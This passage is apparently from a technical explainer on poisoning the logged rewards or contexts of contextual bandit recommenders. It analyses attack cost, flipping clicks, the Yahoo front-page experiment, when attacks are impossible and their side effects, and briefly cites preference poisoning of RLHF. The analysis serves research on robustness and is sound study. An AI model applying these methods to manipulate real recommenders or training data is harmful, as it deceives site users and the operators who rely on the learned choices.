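Every number in the third column follows from the common level. The attack lowered arms 3 and 5 to 0.604 and raised the target to 0.605, which is higher by exactly the margin. Arms 1 and 4 were already below the common level, so the attacker had no reason to change their rewards.

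The level is close to what the averaging rule predicts. If all the arms were equally hard to move, the procedure would start with arms 2 and 3, whose average is about 0.53. Arm 5 scores above this, so it joins, and the average of the three rises to about 0.62. Arm 4, at 0.507, stays out. The actual level was slightly lower than 0.62, which means the target arm was a little harder to move than its two rivals. If arms 3 and 5 were equally hard to move, the balance condition implies that the target arm was about 12% harder. Differences of that size are normal when the number of records for each arm and their contexts are random.

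Ma and colleagues also plotted the changes to individual rewards, sorting the records by how similar their contexts were to the target context. In arms 3 and 5, the attacker lowered the rewards of records with similar contexts and raised those of records whose contexts pointed in the opposite direction. In the target arm, the attacker did the reverse. The changes follow the pattern of positive and negative influences, so roughly half of the rewards in each affected arm went up and half went down. Since three of the five arms changed, the attack altered about 600 of the 1,000 records.

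### Why a longer log does not lower the effort ratio

The example with eight records suggests that a longer log is no harder to attack than a short one, even though each record has less influence. If each arm had 30 records at (1, 0) instead of three, with the same rewards, the best attack would still move all of these rewards to about 0.5. The sum of the squared changes and the sum of the squared original rewards would both be ten times as large, so the effort ratio would still be 0.71.

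A rough calculation, which is not in Ma and colleagues' paper, extends this to the synthetic experiment. It assumes that each of the K arms has m records, that m is much larger than the dimension d, and that the contexts are unit vectors spread evenly over all directions. The matrix $X_a^\top X_a$ is then close to m/d times the identity matrix. If the ridge penalty is negligible, a record with context $x_i$ has an influence of about $(d/m)\,x_i^\top x^*$, and the squared length of $p_a$ is about d/m.

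Shifting arm a's estimate by $c_a$ therefore costs about $c_a^2 m/d$. The original rewards have an average square of about 1/d + σ², where 1/d comes from the linear model and σ² from the noise, so their total over all Km records is Km(1/d + σ²). Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_a c_a^2}{K\,(1 + d\sigma^2)}}.$$

The number of records has cancelled out. With more records, the attacker needs to alter more of them, but each by about the same amount, so the relative size of the changes does not depend on the length of the log. In this approximation, the change to record $i$ is $c_a\,x_i^\top x^*$, the same as if $c_a x^*$ had been added to the arm's parameter vector.

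For the trial in the table, the squared shifts sum to about 0.43, and the formula gives an effort ratio of 0.28. Ma and colleagues don't report the ratio for that trial, but 0.28 is close to the median of 0.26.

The dimension enters through the shifts. The expected reward of an arm for the target context is the product $x^{*\top}\theta_a$ of two random vectors of length 1, and in d dimensions such products typically have a size of about 1/√d. The arms have roughly equal bonuses, because each has about 200 records, so the gaps between scores are mostly gaps between these products. Five draws from a normal distribution average −1.16, −0.50, 0, 0.50 and 1.16 standard deviations when sorted. If the lowest is the target and all prices are equal, the common level is 0.17, the two highest arms come down to it, and the squared shifts add up to about 2.9 squared standard deviations, or 2.9/d. For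 five arms, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2.9}{5d\,(1 + d\sigma^2)}}.$$

With d = 10 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.23. That is somewhat below the reported median, partly because replacing the varying scores with their averages understates the squared gaps. With d = 40, it would be about 0.10.

The effort ratio is smaller at higher dimension because an arm's m records are spread over d directions, so only about m/d records' worth of evidence applies to any one direction. The attacker has to outweigh only that evidence, while the ratio compares the changes with all the rewards in the log. Smaller gaps alone don't explain the lower ratio, because the rewards shrink in the same proportion.

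Real contexts are seldom spread so evenly. If most of a site's visitors resemble the target context, far more of the log is relevant to it and the ratio will be higher than this formula gives. The ratio also leaves out the number of rewards the attacker must alter, which grows with the log. Repeating the trial in the table on a log of 10,000 records would mean altering about 6,000 rewards instead of 600. The longer log would be much harder to attack for someone who has to pay for each alteration or risks discovery with each one.

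## Clicks and other rewards with fixed limits

So far the attacker could give any record any reward, such as 0.97 of a click. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that real feedback has a fixed range, such as click or no click, or one to five stars. A system would filter out values outside that range or flag them as suspicious, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep rewards within it.

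This is easy if the reward can take any value between the limits, as minutes of reading time can. The attacker adds a condition for each record that keeps its altered reward in range. These conditions are known as box constraints. The problem remains convex, because the average of two logs that respect the limits respects them too. With limits of 0 and 1, the best altered value for a reward $y_i$ with influence $p_i$ is

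$$\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ y_i + t_a p_i\}\}.$$

The number $t_a$ is the same for all of arm a's records. It is positive for a target arm whose estimate has to rise and negative for a rival whose estimate has to fall. Without the limits, this rule reduces to the earlier one, which changes each reward in proportion to its influence. A reward already at 1 can't rise, so the rewards that can still rise have to rise by more.

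### Why whole clicks make the problem combinatorial

Clicks are harder to handle because an altered reward must be exactly 0 or 1. The attacker can only flip each reward or leave it alone, so a log of n records has 2ⁿ possible versions. The eight records of the two-arm example have 256 versions, while the count for 8,000 records has more than 2,400 digits.

The set of valid logs is no longer convex. If one successful attack flips a certain reward and another leaves it alone, their average contains half a click, which is invalid. A solver for quadratic programmes moves gradually through valid solutions, which is impossible here because there are no valid logs between one and the next. The problem is now combinatorial, meaning that the attacker must choose a set of records from a finite but enormous number of sets.

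Attacks are simpler to measure when every reward must stay 0 or 1. Each flip changes a reward by exactly 1, so the squared size of the attack, the total absolute change and the number of altered records all equal the number of flips. An attacker who minimizes any of these therefore minimizes the number of flips.

### Solving with fractions, then rounding

To get around this, Ma and colleagues first solve the quadratic programme with each altered reward allowed to be any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.03 or 0.6. They then turn every value above a threshold c into a click and the rest into non-clicks. To choose c, they try 10,000 thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 and discard those that would not make the learner pick the target arm for the target context. Of the rest, they keep the one with the fewest flips.

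In the two-arm example, the attack with fractions moved A's three clicks to 0.4993 and B's three relevant non-clicks to 0.5007. Rounding these rewards to clicks and non-clicks preserves the attack only if the threshold lies between the two values, which flips all six rewards. A lower threshold turns all six into clicks and a higher one turns them all into non-clicks, so the arms tie in either case.

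Each flip of a relevant reward closes the three-click gap by one, so three flips produce a tie and a fourth puts B ahead. The attacker could remove two of A's clicks and add two to B. No threshold produces this attack, because A's three rewards have the same fractional value and so all fall on the same side of any threshold.

The method does worse on the earlier log of sports readers, where A has 30 clicks in 99 showings, B has 4 in 15, and α = 0.5. Removing one of B's clicks is enough to make A win. With fractions allowed and a margin of 0.001, the best attack raises each of A's 69 non-clicks to about 0.012 and lowers each of B's four clicks to about 0.928. Rounding then gives these results:

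| Threshold | What changes | Flips | A wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.012 | All 69 of A's non-clicks become clicks | 69 | Yes |
| From 0.012 to 0.928 | Nothing | 0 | No |
| From 0.928 to just under 1 | All four of B's clicks become non-clicks | 4 | Yes |

The best threshold flips four rewards, though flipping one would be enough. Such ties are common when many people share a context, as in Yahoo's data.

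Rounding can also fail to find a successful attack when one exists, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-arm example, the successful thresholds span only about 0.0013, so roughly 13 of the 10,000 thresholds tried fall in that range. With a margin a hundred times smaller, the range would be narrower than the gap between neighbouring thresholds, and the search could miss it.

The minimum squared size with fractions is still a lower limit on the number of flips, because any valid set of flips also satisfies the easier problem that allows fractions. In the two-arm example that minimum is 1.5, so one flip is too few, but this limit can't tell us whether two or three are enough.

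*iFlipper* (2022) describes a method for changing as few labels as possible in a dataset so that similar people receive similar labels. The method also rounds a fractional solution, but it then undoes flips one at a time for as long as the result still meets the requirement. This repair takes little computation, and in the bandit examples it would cut six flips to four and four flips to one.

### Finding the fewest flips by sorting

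For the learners that Ma and colleagues attack, the attacker doesn't need fractions or thresholds. The method below is not in their paper, but it follows from each arm having its own parameter vector, which means that flipping a reward for one arm changes only that arm's score.

To raise the target arm's score, the attacker flips non-clicks with positive influence and clicks with negative influence. Each flip raises the score by the size of the record's influence, so the attacker sorts the flips from largest to smallest, and the first k give the highest score that k flips can achieve. For each rival, a similar list of clicks with positive influence and non-clicks with negative influence shows how far k flips can lower that rival's score. For every possible number of flips on the target arm, starting from zero, the attacker uses the lists to find how many flips each rival needs to fall behind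 the target by the margin. The smallest total across the target and its rivals is the minimum number of flips the attack needs.

In the two-arm example, an attacker who flips one reward on B must also flip three on A, one who flips two on B must flip two on A, and one who flips three on B must flip one on A, so the total is always four. A computer can process a log of 8,000 records in a fraction of a second, even though the log has an astronomical number of possible versions.

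*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to find how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a classifier's prediction. When there are two classes and the prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the labels, flipping the labels with the largest contributions first gives the exact minimum. The paper extends this to kernel regression, a generalization of ridge regression, where the weights correspond to the influences used here.

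They show that with more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that force one chosen class is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Each flip moves a record's weight from one class to another, which changes two scores at once. When a bandit's arms have separate parameters, changing a logged reward affects only one arm's score. In the version of LinUCB where articles share some parameters, one change can affect several scores, and sorting would no longer be guaranteed to find the minimum number of changes.

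The difficulty of the attack also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who flips people's recorded choices between pairs of answers, from which a model learns what people prefer. This attacker wants the trained model to match a complete target policy, so the effects of the flips must add up to a whole vector, to within a small tolerance. Deciding whether any set of flips does this is NP-hard in general. Forcing one arm for one context is easier because the attacker only has to move one number per arm past a limit.

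### The test on Yahoo's front page

Ma and colleagues tested their rounding method on a public log of about 46 million visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Their attack requires a fixed set of arms, but Yahoo's editors kept adding and removing articles, so they used the period from 7:25 to 10:35 on 1 May, when the same 20 articles stayed available. The learner was OFUL, the context was a six-number description of each visitor, and the attacker could alter the rewards of the first 8,000 visits.

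They chose three target contexts according to how often each appeared in a separate set of test visits. For each, the target article was the one with the lowest score before the attack. All three attacks succeeded with a margin of 0.001:

| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances in the test visits | 5,508 | 106 | 1 |
| Target article | No. 8 | No. 3 | No. 8 |
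| Best threshold | 0.0449 | 0.1911 | 0.0439 |
| Rewards flipped | 82 | 9 | 19 |
| Share of the 8,000 rewards | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Effort ratio | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.275 |

The number of flips doesn't consistently rise with the frequency of the context. The most frequent context took the most flips, which makes sense if the log held more evidence about it, but the second most frequent took fewer than the least frequent. The number also depends on how far the target article is behind the leading one, and Ma and colleagues don't report those distances for the Yahoo attacks.

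Ma and colleagues probably made a mistake in setting σ, the measure of noise that the learner's bonus depends on, to 1/4 for clicks. The standard guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 uses σ = 1/2, and 1/4 is the square of that value. The bonuses were therefore smaller than the theory requires. It is hard to predict how a larger σ would change the number of flips, because it would raise the bonuses of all 20 articles and only the differences between those bonuses matter.

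In all three attacks, every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click, and none removed a click from a rival article. Ma and colleagues also report that the attacks added these false clicks for visitors whose contexts were highly correlated with the target context.

The low click rate explains much of this. If about 3% of an article's showings lead to a click, an attacker can lower its average reward by at most 0.03 but raise it by as much as 0.97. The target article also started last of 20 articles, and a false click on it narrows the gap to all the others at once.

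In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues prove a related result for a UCB learner that ignores the context, when the attacker adds false records before the learner starts. Suppose the target arm's true average is very near the lowest possible reward. Then any attack that makes UCB pick this arm in nearly every round, with an attack cost of the smallest possible order, must use a substantial share of its false records to raise the target's average. The attack they construct uses about two thirds. The other arms' averages can't fall below the lowest possible reward either, so lowering them has a limited effect. The same limit restricts Ma and colleagues' attacker, who edits existing records instead of adding new ones.

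The rounding rule also favoured false clicks. With a threshold of 0.0449, a non-click becomes a click if the fractional solution raises it above 0.0449, but a real click disappears only if that solution lowers it by more than 0.95. A threshold high enough to remove clicks easily would add hardly any. One threshold can do both only if the fractional solution moves some non-clicks above some clicks, as it barely did in the two-arm example. The Yahoo results therefore don't show that adding false clicks alone took the fewest flips. A mix of added and removed clicks might have needed fewer than 82, and sorting would have found it.

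### How small is 82 false clicks?

Ma and colleagues conclude that the attacker "only needs to spend little cost", because 82 flips are few compared with 8,000 rewards. But most of those rewards are zeros, and most belong to other articles. Two comparisons they don't make are more informative, and both can be calculated from their published figures.

Based on the effort ratios, the log had about 250 real clicks. Allowing for rounding in the published ratios, 251 is the only whole number that fits all three attacks. The 82 false clicks therefore increased the clicks in the log by about a third.

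The other comparison is with the records of the target article, and it depends on how Yahoo chose what to show. Li and colleagues explain that the visits came from a group of users who received articles picked at random from the pool. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019), which uses the same dataset, specifies that the choice was uniform among 20 articles. Each article should therefore have about 400 of the 8,000 records, give or take 20 or so. If the target article had an average number of real clicks, it had about 12 or 13. The table shows what the attacks did on these assumptions:

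| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clicks compared with all real clicks | 33% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of the target article's records altered | 21% | 2% | 5% |
| Target article's click rate after the attack, from about 3% | 24% | 5% | 8% |

So the attack on the most frequent context altered about a fifth of the target article's records and multiplied its click rate by seven or eight. The altered records are a small share of the log, but an audit of click rates by article would have a good chance of detecting the change. The nine flips for the middle context are few by any of these measures.

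Most of the 82 false clicks also can't have been credited to visitors with exactly the target context. That context made up about 3.4% of the test visits. If it was equally common in the training visits, only 13 or 14 of the target article's 400 records had it. In that case, the attack credited at least about 68 of the false clicks to other visitors with similar descriptions, which helps explain why it also changed the articles chosen for many other users.

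Ma and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the size of the dataset. They say that the chosen period contained 243,667 visits, of which they used the first 8,000 for training and the "remaining" 163,667 for testing, but these add up to 171,667, which is 72,000 too few. A training set of 80,000 would make the total correct but contradict their other figures. They give 82 flips as 1.0% of the rewards, which is right for 8,000. The 251 clicks in the training set are 3.1% of 8,000 visits, but would be only 0.3% of 80,000. *Double Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports an average click rate of 3.4% for randomly chosen articles in Yahoo's data. The attacked log almost certainly had 8,000 records, and the error is in the total or in the description of the test set.

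At the average rate of traffic in that period, 8,000 visits would arrive in about six minutes. A site that retrains nightly would have a much longer log. Li and colleagues counted about 4.7 million visits in the random group on 1 May alone. If the number of flips grew in proportion to the log, the attack on the most frequent context would need about 48,000 false clicks for a day's data. The real number could be quite different, because the pool of articles changed during the day and a longer log would reduce both the bonuses and the chance differences between articles, probably leaving a smaller gap to close.

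Because the articles were displayed at random, the test also differs from an attack on a site that runs its own bandit. A bandit would have shown the target, the lowest-scoring article, to few visitors, so the target might have had a few dozen records instead of 400. Each false click would then have moved the target's estimate further, and the attacker would have had fewer non-clicks to flip.

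## When no change of rewards can succeed

All the attacks that Ma and colleagues report in detail succeeded, but their quadratic programme doesn't always have a solution. In the earlier log of articles A and B, no politics reader has seen either article, so both estimated rewards for politics readers are zero whatever rewards the attacker writes into the log. With LinUCB's constant α, both articles score α, and no change of rewards can break the tie.

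Ma and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of obstacle if the attacker can set rewards to any value. Write $b_a$ for arm a's exploration bonus at the target context, $\alpha_a\sqrt{x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x^*}$. A strong attack is impossible exactly when at least one rival arm a satisfies both of these conditions:

$$X_{a^*}x^* = 0 \ \text{ and } \ X_a x^* = 0, \qquad\qquad b_{a^*} < b_a + \varepsilon.$$

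Each entry of $X_a x^*$ is the inner product of the target context with one context logged for arm a. The first condition means that every context logged for either arm is orthogonal to the target context. The second means that the target arm's bonus doesn't exceed the rival's by the required margin.

### Why the conditions are exact

The proof starts from the influences $p_a = X_aV_a^{-1}x^*$, which are all zero exactly when $X_ax^* = 0$. If $X_ax^* = 0$, then $V_ax^* = \lambda x^*$, so $V_a^{-1}x^* = x^*/\lambda$ and $p_a = X_ax^*/\lambda = 0$. Conversely, suppose $p_a = 0$ and let $z = V_a^{-1}x^*$, so that $X_az = 0$. Then $x^* = V_az = \lambda z$, so $X_ax^* = \lambda X_az = 0$.

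Suppose first that at least one of the target arm's records has some influence. The attacker can then raise the target arm's estimate, changing only its rewards, until its score exceeds every other arm's by ε. This always works because rewards have no limit and changing the target arm's rewards doesn't affect any other arm's estimate.

Suppose that none of the target arm's records has any influence. Its score then stays at $b_{a^*}$, so the attacker needs every rival's score to be at most $b_{a^*} - \varepsilon$. The attacker can lower a rival's score that far if at least one of the rival's records has some influence. A rival with no such record keeps a score of $b_a$ whatever its rewards are, and the attack fails if even one of these rivals has $b_a > b_{a^*} - \varepsilon$.

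When an arm has no overlapping records, its bonus simplifies to $\alpha_a\|x^*\|/\sqrt\lambda$. The second condition then becomes

$$(\alpha_{a^*} - \alpha_a)\,\|x^*\| < \varepsilon\sqrt\lambda.$$

LinUCB uses the same α for every arm, so the left side is zero and the condition always holds. OFUL's $\alpha_a$ grows as the arm gains records, including records of quite different people. With the OFUL settings used earlier for the two articles, α is 2.63 for A and 2.48 for B, so no change of rewards can get B shown to politics readers.

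### Four arms with one record each

Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four arms, three-dimensional contexts and the OFUL learner. Arm 4 is the target. They set σ = S = λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the margin ε = 1.

An attack can fail only where arm 4's single record, (2, 0, 0), has no overlap with the target context. This means that the first coordinate of the target context must be zero, which leaves a plane. Arm 1's record, (1, 0, 0), has no overlap with any context in that plane either, so only the lengths of the bonuses matter there. The determinants of $V_1$ and $V_4$ are 2 and 5, which gives

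$$\alpha_1 = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{0.05}} + 1 \approx 3.585, \qquad \alpha_4 = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt5}{0.05}} + 1 \approx 3.757.$$

Arm 1 therefore blocks every context in the plane with length below 1/(3.757 − 3.585), or about 5.83 before rounding the two values. The blocked region is a disc around the origin. The same calculation for the other arms gives these regions:

| Rival | Logged context | α | Blocked contexts, all with first coordinate 0 |
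|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.585 | Disc of radius 5.83 |
| Arm 2 | (0, −1, 1) | 3.663 | Contexts with equal second and third coordinates, up to length 10.6 |
| Arm 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 3.757 | The whole third axis |

Arms 1 and 2 don't prevent the attack on long contexts, because the target's lead in bonus over them grows with the length of the context while the margin stays the same. Arm 3 has the same α as the target, so the target never gains a lead in bonus over it on the third axis. The attack always fails at the origin because every arm scores zero there.

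The disc's radius is proportional to the margin. With a margin of 0.001, the radius falls from 5.83 to about 0.006. As the margin approaches zero, the regions blocked by arms 1 and 2 shrink to the origin, but arm 3 still blocks the third axis. Even a weak attack fails on that axis, because arms 3 and 4 tie.

Adding a second record, (0, 0, 0.5), to arm 1 leaves it able to block only contexts on the second axis, up to length 7.77. The blocked set changes from a disc to a line segment that extends beyond the old disc. For example, an attacker could force the target arm at (0, 7, 0) before the record was added but can't afterwards, because the new record raises arm 1's α to 3.628, which reduces the target's lead in bonus.

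Adding another record, (0, 1, 0), this time for the target arm, leaves arms 1 and 2 blocking only the origin. Arm 3 now blocks the third axis only up to length 8.13.

### Why more records give the attacker more choice

More data can open a learner to attack at more contexts, because each record adds a reward that the attacker can change. An arm with no relevant records gets its whole score from the bonus, which the attacker can't change. Once the target arm's logged contexts span all d dimensions, an attacker who can set rewards to any value can force that arm for any context except zero.

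Ma and colleagues expect real logs to be long enough for this, since the target arm's contexts and each rival arm's contexts need only span the space together. When the margin is fixed, a new record can still make a particular attack impossible, as the context (0, 7, 0) shows.

Some ways of describing people make blocked contexts very rare. In Yahoo's visitor descriptions, no number is negative and the last is always 1. The inner product of any two visitors' descriptions is therefore at least 1, so a single record of an article affects every visitor's estimated reward for it. If rewards can take any value, an attack can be blocked only when the target article and a rival article both have no records.

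Even when the theorem shows that an attack exists, the attack may need absurd rewards. In the original four-arm log, suppose the target context is (0.01, 0, 1). The target arm's record has an influence of 0.004, so raising the arm's estimate by 1 requires raising that record's reward by 250. If the first coordinate were exactly zero, no change to that reward would raise the estimate.

### When rewards must lie between 0 and 1

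The theorem assumes unbounded rewards, but if rewards are clicks, the attacker can't raise one by 250. A separate test for rewards between 0 and 1 follows directly from the influences.

The attacker gets the highest possible estimate for the target arm by setting its rewards to 1 where the influence is positive and to 0 where it is negative. Doing the opposite gives the lowest possible estimate for each rival. A strong attack exists exactly when

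$$\sum_i \max(p_{a^*,i},0) + b_{a^*} \ \ge\ \sum_i \min(p_{a,i},0) + b_a + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne a^*,$$

where $p_{a,i}$ is the influence of arm a's i-th record. The attacker can make all these changes in the same log because the arms have separate parameters. If the inequality holds for every rival, that log is a successful attack, though usually not the smallest. If it fails for one rival, no permitted rewards can put the target ahead of that rival by ε.

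The test is just as exact when rewards are clicks, because the log it constructs contains only zeros and ones. So if an attack can succeed with fractional rewards, one can also succeed with only zeros and ones.

Suppose the news site adds a third article, C, which no sports reader has seen, and uses the LinUCB formula with α = 2.36. C's score for sports readers is 2.36. Article A has been shown to 99 of them. Even if the attacker changed every one of those visits to a click, A's estimate would be 0.99, its bonus 0.24 and its score only 1.23. If rewards had no upper limit, the attacker could still raise A's score above C's by giving A an average of more than 2.1 clicks per showing.

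The protection doesn't last long. The learner keeps picking C for sports readers while C's score is highest, and each pick lowers C's bonus. After three sports readers have seen C, the bonus is 1.18, and an attacker who deletes any clicks C received can put A ahead.

Limits on rewards also change the effect of extra data. More showings of C help the attacker by shrinking C's bonus, but more showings of A would hurt the attacker. With α = 2.36, the highest score an attacker can give A is 2.17 after one showing, 1.53 after 15 and 1.23 after 99. Each new record of A lets the attacker raise A's estimate slightly, but it reduces A's bonus by more.

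### Several target contexts at once

An attacker who wants the same arm for several contexts must satisfy the conditions for all of them at once. This can be impossible even when each context is easy to attack on its own.

The clearest conflict is between a context x and its opposite, −x. Each arm's estimate for −x is the negative of its estimate for x, while its bonus is the same for both. The target arm has to satisfy

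$$x^\top\hat\theta_{a^*} + b_{a^*} \ge x^\top\hat\theta_a + b_a + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad -x^\top\hat\theta_{a^*} + b_{a^*} \ge -x^\top\hat\theta_a + b_a + \varepsilon.$$

Adding these inequalities cancels the estimates and leaves $b_{a^*} \ge b_a + \varepsilon$. Unless the target's bonus exceeds every rival's by at least $\varepsilon$, no log with the same contexts can make the target win for both people, however large the rewards.

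This could happen on a site that describes readers by one number, from −1 for the political left to +1 for the right. Under the linear model, whatever attracts one side repels the other equally. If the attacker makes article A more attractive to readers at +1, the program must predict that readers at −1 will like it less.

Adding a second entry that is always 1 to each context removes the conflict. The contexts become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the attacker can raise A's predicted reward in both by raising the weight on the second entry. More generally, an attacker who can set rewards to any value can force the target arm for any finite number of target contexts at once if those contexts all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin and the contexts in the target arm's records span the space. If every context has a constant entry of 1, the attacker can also do this for an infinite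 set of contexts of bounded length.

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and there are several target contexts, the attacker can't tell whether an attack is possible just by setting each reward to its best limit, because the same reward may need to be high for one context and low for another. The attacker has to solve a linear programme instead, or search through combinations if each reward must be exactly 0 or 1, as with clicks.

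### Arms that share one parameter vector

Some learners use features of each arm instead of features of the people, and one unknown parameter vector θ determines every arm's rewards. Changing one reward therefore moves the estimates for all the arms. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that this dependence can protect the learner from an attacker who alters rewards while the learner is running.

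They call a setting attackable if, for any learner whose average regret falls to zero, the attacker can make it pick the target arm in all but a vanishing share of T rounds, with a total change to the rewards that also vanishes relative to T. Their simplest counterexample has three arms, with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The first is the target, and the true parameter vector is (1, 1), so the expected rewards are 1, 3 and 1.

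If an attack succeeded, LinUCB would pick the target in almost every round and observe its true reward nearly every time, so it would estimate the second entry of θ as close to 1. The attacker could still influence the first entry, but the features of the other two arms add up to (0, 4), so their estimated rewards add up to about 4 whatever that entry is. At least one of them is about 2 or higher, and LinUCB would choose that arm over the target, whose estimated reward is about 1. Without the third arm, the attacker could succeed by making the rewards look as if θ were (−2, 1), which gives the second arm an expected reward of 0.

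The general test looks for a false parameter vector $\tilde\theta$ that leaves the target's reward unchanged and makes every other arm look worse. Writing $\tilde x$ for the target's features and $x_a$ for those of another arm, Wang and colleagues solve

$$\max_{\varepsilon,\tilde\theta}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x^\top\tilde\theta \ge \varepsilon + x_a^\top\tilde\theta,\quad \tilde x^\top\tilde\theta = \tilde x^\top\theta,\quad \|\tilde\theta\|_2 \le 1.$$

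The last condition keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones when the features and parameters are scaled to length at most 1. The setting is attackable exactly when the largest ε is positive. An attacker who doesn't know θ can first use the arms' features alone to check whether any parameter vector would make the target best. The attacker then has to estimate the target's true reward and solve the programme with that estimate. A poor estimate may give the wrong answer.

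Wang and colleagues describe contextual bandits with separate parameters as always attackable. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ma and colleagues, because the two results concern different situations. The claim by Wang and colleagues rests on work by Garcelon and colleagues about a learner that keeps gathering data over a long run, where every arm's expected reward is positive. The theorem concerns whether retraining on a fixed log can produce one particular choice, and the log may contain nothing relevant to that choice.

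Likewise, the three-arm example is safe from an attack on a running bandit but not from every attack on a stored log, because an offline attacker can also change the target's own rewards. If the logged features span both dimensions and rewards are unbounded, the attacker can move the shared estimate to (0, −M). The target's estimated reward is then −M and the others' are −2M, so the bandit chooses the target if M is large enough to outweigh the bonuses.

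This requires negative rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1, LinUCB never picks the target in this example, with or without an attack. The target's features are a quarter of the sum of the other two arms' features, so its estimate is a quarter of the sum of their estimates, and its bonus is at most a quarter of the sum of their bonuses. At least one of the other arms therefore scores at least twice as much as the target. Since the target's estimate can't be negative here, its score is positive, and that arm's score is strictly higher.

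*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next. With only one step, its programme reduces to the one for bandits. The proof also works if a limit on each change of reward replaces the limit on the parameter vector.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with 100 learned environments for each prediction (attackable or robust). Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments predicted to be attackable and failed in 88% to 95% of those predicted to be robust, depending on the task and the measure of success. They caution that the result may not hold for the original tasks.

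Whether an attack can succeed can also depend on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) considers learners that choose several arms together, such as a ranked list of search results. In some of these settings, an attacker who knows the reward distributions can succeed, but one who has to learn them cannot.

### Changing the context instead

An attacker who can't succeed by changing rewards may still succeed by giving the learner a false description of the user. Garcelon and colleagues work out when this is possible for LinUCB with a separate parameter vector for each arm. Their condition uses the arms' confidence ellipsoids. An arm's UCB score for the context $x$ is the largest value of $x^\top\theta$ over all $\theta$ in that arm's ellipsoid.

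The convex hull of the rivals' ellipsoids consists of all weighted averages of their points. A false context that makes the target arm win exists exactly when some point of the target's ellipsoid lies outside this hull. In that case, a plane separates the point from the hull, and a context perpendicular to that plane gives the target the highest score. The attacker can lengthen this context to obtain any margin. If the target's ellipsoid lies entirely inside the hull, then for every context at least one rival scores at least as high as the target.

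The two kinds of attack fail for different reasons. Changing rewards moves the centres of the ellipsoids but not their shapes or the context, so it can bring a target arm out of the hull if the arm has suitable records. Changing the context doesn't move the ellipsoids, so it can't help an arm inside the hull. But it can work even when no records overlap with the true context, because the attacker can present a different context.

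In Jester, a collection of joke ratings, Garcelon and colleagues found that 5% of the arms' true parameter vectors lay inside the hull of the others. The figure was 8% for MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and 20% for their artificial data. When they solved the full attack on LinUCB, the learner picked a target arm over 99.9% of the time on both real datasets and 88% of the time on the artificial one.

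Garcelon and colleagues also tried a faster method that requires the centre of the target's ellipsoid to lie outside the hull. It succeeded 98% of the time on Jester but only 4% on MovieLens and 14% on the artificial data. They attribute Jester's high rate to its well-separated arms. Poor separation can't fully explain the low rate on MovieLens, where only 8% of the true vectors lay inside the hull. The width of the rivals' ellipsoids probably mattered too, since arms with few records have wide ellipsoids, which can enclose the target's centre even when the true vectors are far apart.

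## Whose choices change besides the target's

A successful attack usually changes the arm chosen for other contexts as well as the target. The altered rewards shift an arm's estimated parameter vector, and the learner uses the same vector to score that arm in every context. In Yahoo's data, an attack aimed at a context that appeared only once among the test visits changed the article chosen for about half of all visits.

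### The side effect fraction

Let a(x) be the arm the learner picks for context x before the attack, and a′(x) the arm it picks afterwards. Ma and colleagues define the side effect fraction as

$$s = \int \mathbf 1[a(x)\neq a'(x)]\,P(x)\,dx.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two arms differ and 0 otherwise, and P describes how often each context occurs. The fraction is therefore the probability that the attack changes the choice for a person drawn at random. The fraction includes people with the target context, which matters only if that context is common.

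Ma and colleagues estimate the fraction by drawing m contexts from P and computing the share for which the learner's choice changes. The standard error is proportional to 1/√m. Their simulations used m = 1,000, so for a true fraction of 0.3 the standard error is about 0.014.

The measure counts every change equally, whether a reader now gets the target article, no longer gets it, or has moved between two articles of nearly equal appeal. It therefore shows how widely an attack changes choices, but not how much harm it does.

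### Why the affected contexts form rays

Multiplying a context x by a positive number c multiplies every arm's estimated reward and exploration bonus by c. The order of the arms' scores stays the same, so the learner picks the same arm for cx as for x. An attack that changes the choice for x from one arm to another therefore makes the same change for every cx with c > 0, which are the contexts on the ray from the origin through x.

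Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for strong attacks. If the target arm leads by at least ε at x, it also leads by at least ε at cx for every c > 1, because its lead grows in proportion to c. For c between 0 and 1, the target arm still leads, but possibly by less than ε.

Neither result shows how many people have contexts on the affected rays. In the simulations, every context has length 1, so each ray contains exactly one context. In Yahoo's data, no two different contexts lie on the same ray, because the last entry is always 1 and rescaling a context would change it. Ma and colleagues call both results weak and use experiments to measure the fraction of people affected.

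### How the attack reaches other people

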